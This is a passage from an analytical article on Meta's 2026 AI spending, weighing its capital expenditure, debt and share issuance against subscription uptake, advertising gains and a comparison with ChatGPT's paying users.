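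Profit also understates current spending on AI. Meta spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it, which accountants call depreciation, instead of subtracting the full price from profit in the quarter it buys the machine. In the second quarter Meta recorded $6.4 billion of depreciation and amortization while spending nearly five times as much on new assets. Most of the cost of what it bought in 2026 will come out of profits in 2027 and later.

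Free cash flow shows the spending sooner. It fell from $12.4 billion in the first quarter to below zero in the third. The settlement was probably not the main cause, because Meta is to pay the states over about ten years. Cash from operations was slightly higher in the third quarter than in the first, at $32.8 billion, but capital expenditure had overtaken it.

Meta's net income rose 264% in the same quarter, to $9.86 billion. Meta had taken a very large one-time tax charge a year earlier, so the increase can't be used to judge AI's effect on profit.

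### What the forecasts imply for the full year

In July Meta expected its 2026 operating income to exceed the $83.3 billion it made in 2025, but its October forecasts imply slightly less than that at best. It expected fourth-quarter revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion, which would bring the year's total to between $255 billion and $258 billion. Subtracting the forecast total expenses of $175 billion to $179 billion leaves operating income of between $76 billion and $83 billion.

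The settlement again explains the difference. Between July and October, Meta raised both ends of its expense forecast by $10 billion, almost exactly the size of the settlement charge. Without the charge, Meta would still be on course to exceed its 2025 profit by $2 billion to $9 billion. AI has slowed profit growth in 2026, but profit may shrink because of lawsuits.

### Fifteen million subscriptions and trials

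At the launch on 15 September, Meta said it had reached 15 million "subscriptions and trials" to date. This is the only official figure on uptake, but a poor measure of how many people pay.

People on a free trial pay nothing, and some cancel before the first charge. Someone who subscribes to Instagram Plus and WhatsApp Plus separately may count twice, and "to date" could include people who had already left. Meta gave no breakdown by plan, but the AI plans were still in limited testing until that day, while the single-app plans had been going on sale around the world since late May. So nearly all of the 15 million were probably for story tools and chat themes. Meta has not published how many people pay for more AI.

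If all 15 million paid $3.99 a month, Meta would take in about $720 million a year (15 million × $3.99 × 12). The total could be higher if many were businesses on more expensive plans, but it is more likely to be lower because of trials, the cheaper WhatsApp plan and lower prices in countries like India, where a single-app plan costs less than a dollar.

Outside estimates put in-app revenue at $1.2 million a day for Instagram and $528,000 for Facebook, but it is unclear who made them. *Meta's subscription push lifts Instagram in-app purchase revenue 475 percent* (Rojas, 2026) credits the same figures first to Appfigures and then to Apptopia, both companies that track app sales. *Meta розширює можливості підписки з орієнтацією на штучний інтелект* (Сизов, 2026) credits Appfigures, but the links on that name lead to Apptopia's website. The source is almost certainly Apptopia, since two firms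 are unlikely to arrive independently at increases of exactly 475% and 143%.

The estimates cover every purchase people make inside the two apps, including Meta Verified and the money fans pay to creators. When Meta Verified was new, Appfigures' *Instagram's Copy of Twitter's Blue Check Raked In More than $15M* (2023) separated it from the badges and creator subscriptions that Instagram was already selling. The estimates exclude WhatsApp and subscriptions that people buy on the web.

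Together the two apps were taking in $1.73 million a day, or about $630 million a year. But over the previous eight weeks, Instagram had already averaged $209,000 a day and Facebook about $217,000. The increase was therefore $1.3 million a day, which Rojas works out at $475 million a year. The increase is a better measure of the new plans' effect than the total, though the earlier eight weeks must include some sales of Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus.

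The timing of the figures is a bigger problem than the baseline. Rojas describes them as showing the effect of Meta One since its launch, but they are for the week of 9 September, and Meta One launched on the 15th. The data firm was mostly measuring uptake of the single-app plans, before most people could buy Core or Premium.

A single week is also a bad basis for a yearly figure, because a monthly subscription charges people on the day they join and then not again for a month. Suppose the whole increase came from new monthly subscribers, and all of them stayed:

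- If nobody else joined after that week, Meta would collect about $9 million a month from them, or $109 million a year.
- If people kept joining at the same rate for one month and then stopped, it would collect $475 million a year.
- If they kept joining at that rate all year, the total for the first twelve months would pass $3 billion.

So the estimate of $475 million assumes a particular middle case, which one week of data can't confirm. It works out at around 10 million payments of $3.99 a month, which is plausible given Meta's figure of 15 million subscriptions and trials.

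Americans accounted for 32% of Instagram's in-app revenue and 39% of Facebook's after the jump, about 10% above their usual share. Rojas takes this to mean that Americans are subscribing at a higher rate than people elsewhere. But they might only be paying higher prices, since Meta charges several times as much in the US as in India for the same chat themes.

Analysts expect much larger sums later. BNP Paribas forecasts that subscriptions will add $13.5 billion in revenue by 2028, and the bank Truist expects $20 billion by 2030. If the BNP Paribas figure is for a single year, Meta would need about 280 million people paying $3.99 a month, or 56 million on Premium, to reach it. By comparison, Snapchat has about 25 million subscribers.

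### How many subscribers would cover 1%

Meta would need about 5.7 million Premium subscribers, each paying $239.88 a year, to cover 1% of its forecast spending. This is based on the midpoint of July's forecast, $137.5 billion, 1% of which is $1.375 billion. With October's midpoint of $140 billion, the number rises to 5.8 million.

That is before Apple and Google take their share, which is commonly up to 30% of a subscription bought through their app stores. Meta keeps more when someone signs up on its website.

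| Plan | Price a month | Subscribers needed to cover $1.4 billion a year | The same, after a 30% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram Plus | $3.99 | 29.2 million | 41.8 million |
| Core | $7.99 | 14.6 million | 20.9 million |
| Premium | $19.99 | 5.8 million | 8.3 million |

The table is still too kind to the AI plans, because it treats the subscribers as free to serve. A person on Premium has presumably paid in order to generate lots of pictures and videos. If c is what that costs Meta per month, f is the store's share and P is the price, then:

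subscribers needed = $1.4 billion / (12 × (P × (1 − f) − c))

Meta doesn't disclose c, the monthly computing cost per subscriber. If c were $5, with a 30% fee, Meta would need 13 million Premium subscribers, more than twice the simple answer. A subscriber who used $14 of computing a month would contribute nothing, so Meta has good reason to keep its usage limits and to be vague about them.

Meta would need 584 million Premium subscribers to cover all $140 billion, even if it paid no fees and serving them cost nothing. That is 16% of the 3.64 billion people who use its apps each day. The midpoint of the forecast has risen by $15 billion since January, which is over 20 times what Instagram and Facebook seem to take in from all in-app purchases in a year.

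A data center lasts much longer than a year, so several years of subscriptions could pay for one year's building. A group of 1.2 million Premium subscribers who stayed for five years would also bring in $1.4 billion. But Meta is going to build more in 2027, and if it keeps spending at this level, it needs the full amount every year.

### The same computers also sell advertising

Subscriptions don't have to cover all of Meta's spending on AI. A server that makes a video for a subscriber in the evening can help train a model that chooses ads overnight, and Meta's advertising business is so large that small improvements to it are worth more than all the subscriptions the company has sold.

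At the second quarter's rate, Meta earns about $237 billion a year from advertising, so a 1% increase would add $2.4 billion. Earning the same amount from Premium would take 9.9 million subscribers, each of whom would have to decide to pay. Advertisers spend more when their ads work slightly better, without Instagram users having to decide anything. A rise of about 0.6% in advertising revenue would cover 1% of the capital expenditure.

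This is a strong argument for some spending on AI, but the effect would have to be much larger to justify $140 billion. If what Meta buys this year lasts five years on average, the company has to earn an extra $28 billion a year, or 12% of its current advertising revenue, just to get the money back, before electricity, staff or any profit. That covers only what it buys in 2026. If it spent the same every year, after five years the extra income would have to reach $140 billion a year, well over half of current advertising revenue.

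Growth of that size is plausible for Meta. Its advertising revenue was $26.4 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, an increase of 30%. It is hard to know how much of this AI caused, since more people used the apps and Meta showed each of them more ads. Meta can test a new ranking model by giving it to some users and withholding it from others, so it should know fairly well what each improvement earns. It is much harder for anyone to predict how many improvements the next $10 billion of servers will lead to.

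### The case Meta makes, and the doubts

Mark Zuckerberg puts advertising first when he defends the spending. With the July results, he said that AI was "accelerating our core business today", then named new products and opportunities in selling to businesses. On that day's call, he also mentioned outside offers for Meta's computing capacity, which give the company a fallback if its own products disappoint. Susan Li tied revenue on the same call to engagement and how well Meta makes money from it. Subscriptions are still a tiny part of revenue.

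By October Zuckerberg was more confident. "Our investments are paying off," he said in the results Meta (2026) published on the 21st. He singled out the Muse agent and the Muse Wonder model as milestones but didn't mention Meta One, which had gone on general sale during the quarter. The omission is unsurprising, since a few hundred million dollars a year from subscriptions would be small compared with Meta's quarterly revenue of $64.6 billion.

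Meta's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading. Patton (2026), in *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*, treated the legal costs as something Meta could easily absorb. A year earlier, in October 2025, the shares fell after Meta reported its results, although revenue had grown by the same 26%. The analyst Debra Aho Williamson told Newsday at the time that the growth made it clear AI was working in Meta's ad products. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* also praised the advertising business, but warned in its headline of an "avalanche" of AI costs to come.

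Morningstar was right about the costs. Quarterly capital expenditure rose 80% over the following year, from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion. Revenue grew no faster at the end of that year than at the start, but 26% growth on a larger base meant a bigger increase in dollars, about $13.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 against $10.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Whether the spending was justified depends on what would have happened to advertising without the new servers, which can't be determined from the accounts.

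Melissa Otto of S&P Global wrote before the October results that investors still wanted clarity on how the spending would turn into returns for shareholders. That complaint seems fair, since Meta forecasts its spending precisely but describes the expected returns only in general terms. Its AI commitments also extend well beyond this year. Rijo puts them at $454.52 billion, more than three times the capital expenditure forecast for 2026.

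Meta's AI spending already affects shareholders directly. The company bought back $22.9 billion of its own shares in the first half of 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. In October it announced an offering of $22.5 billion in new ordinary shares, alongside preferred shares that later convert into ordinary ones. It priced the whole sale at $37.5 billion, according to *Meta, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Existing shareholders will own a smaller part of the company, and they will want the data centers to earn enough to make up for it.

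Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which sell Meta its chips, indicated that they might buy up to $5 billion of those shares between them, on the same terms as other buyers. In February, AMD had already given Meta the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a penny each, in stages, as Meta buys AMD's chips. Cape Fear Advisors argue that deals like this make the invoice price of a chip misleading. If AMD's shares do well, Meta's computing will have cost it less than its capital expenditure suggests.

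Meta is also borrowing. Its long-term debt rose from $58.7 billion to $83.7 billion in the first half of the year. In November it borrowed another €9 billion in its first euro bond, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065*. Investors ordered almost six times the amount on offer, which suggests they expect to be repaid. The interest on the bond is about €479 million a year, slightly more than the entire estimated increase in Instagram's and Facebook's in-app revenue.

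Cutting other spending currently helps Meta cover its AI costs more than subscriptions do. Meta expects Reality Labs to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027, and it is moving some of that division's investment to AI. Saving $3 billion a year equals the annual revenue from 12.5 million Premium subscriptions. The cuts may also make Meta more inclined to charge for features on its glasses, because the division that makes them has less room for losses.

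### How uptake compares with ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 50 million paying consumers and over 900 million weekly users, so between 5% and 6% of its weekly users paid. Meta's 15 million subscriptions and trials equal 0.4% of the people who use its apps each day. Both companies' counts have probably changed, since OpenAI's is ten months old and Meta's is nearly three months old.

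Even so, the comparison makes Meta look better than it should. OpenAI was counting people who paid for AI, at $8 a month or more in the US, while most of Meta's 15 million subscribers probably had a plan without any AI. A proper comparison would measure Core and Premium subscribers as a share of the billion or more people who use Meta AI each month. If all 15 million had been on an AI plan, that share would still have been only about 1.5%.

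Instagram and Facebook also account for a small share of sales inside phone apps. At the rate of September 2026, they would together take in about $157 million a quarter, less than 0.4% of the $43.5 billion that apps took in worldwide in the first quarter of that year. ChatGPT earned more than any other AI app in that quarter, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Global IAP revenue hits $43.5B in Q1 2026*. Social apps can sell far more than Instagram and Facebook do. In *September Was a Mixed Month for Streamers*, Ariel estimates that TikTok made $315 million after store fees in September 2025 alone, about six times what Instagram and Facebook together took in a year later.

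But Meta has had much less time. OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Plus in early 2023, while Meta's single-app plans had been on sale worldwide for less than four months when it announced the 15 million. Meta can also advertise a subscription to billions of people at almost no cost, inside apps they open every day.

By mid-October Meta was devoting an estimated 39% of its own ad spending to the Muse agent, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). The app passed 10 million US downloads within 40 days, which only 11 other apps had done. Around 30% of its American users were still using it after a week. Meta doesn't list Muse among the benefits of any personal plan, so these figures show interest in Meta's AI but not whether anyone would pay for it.
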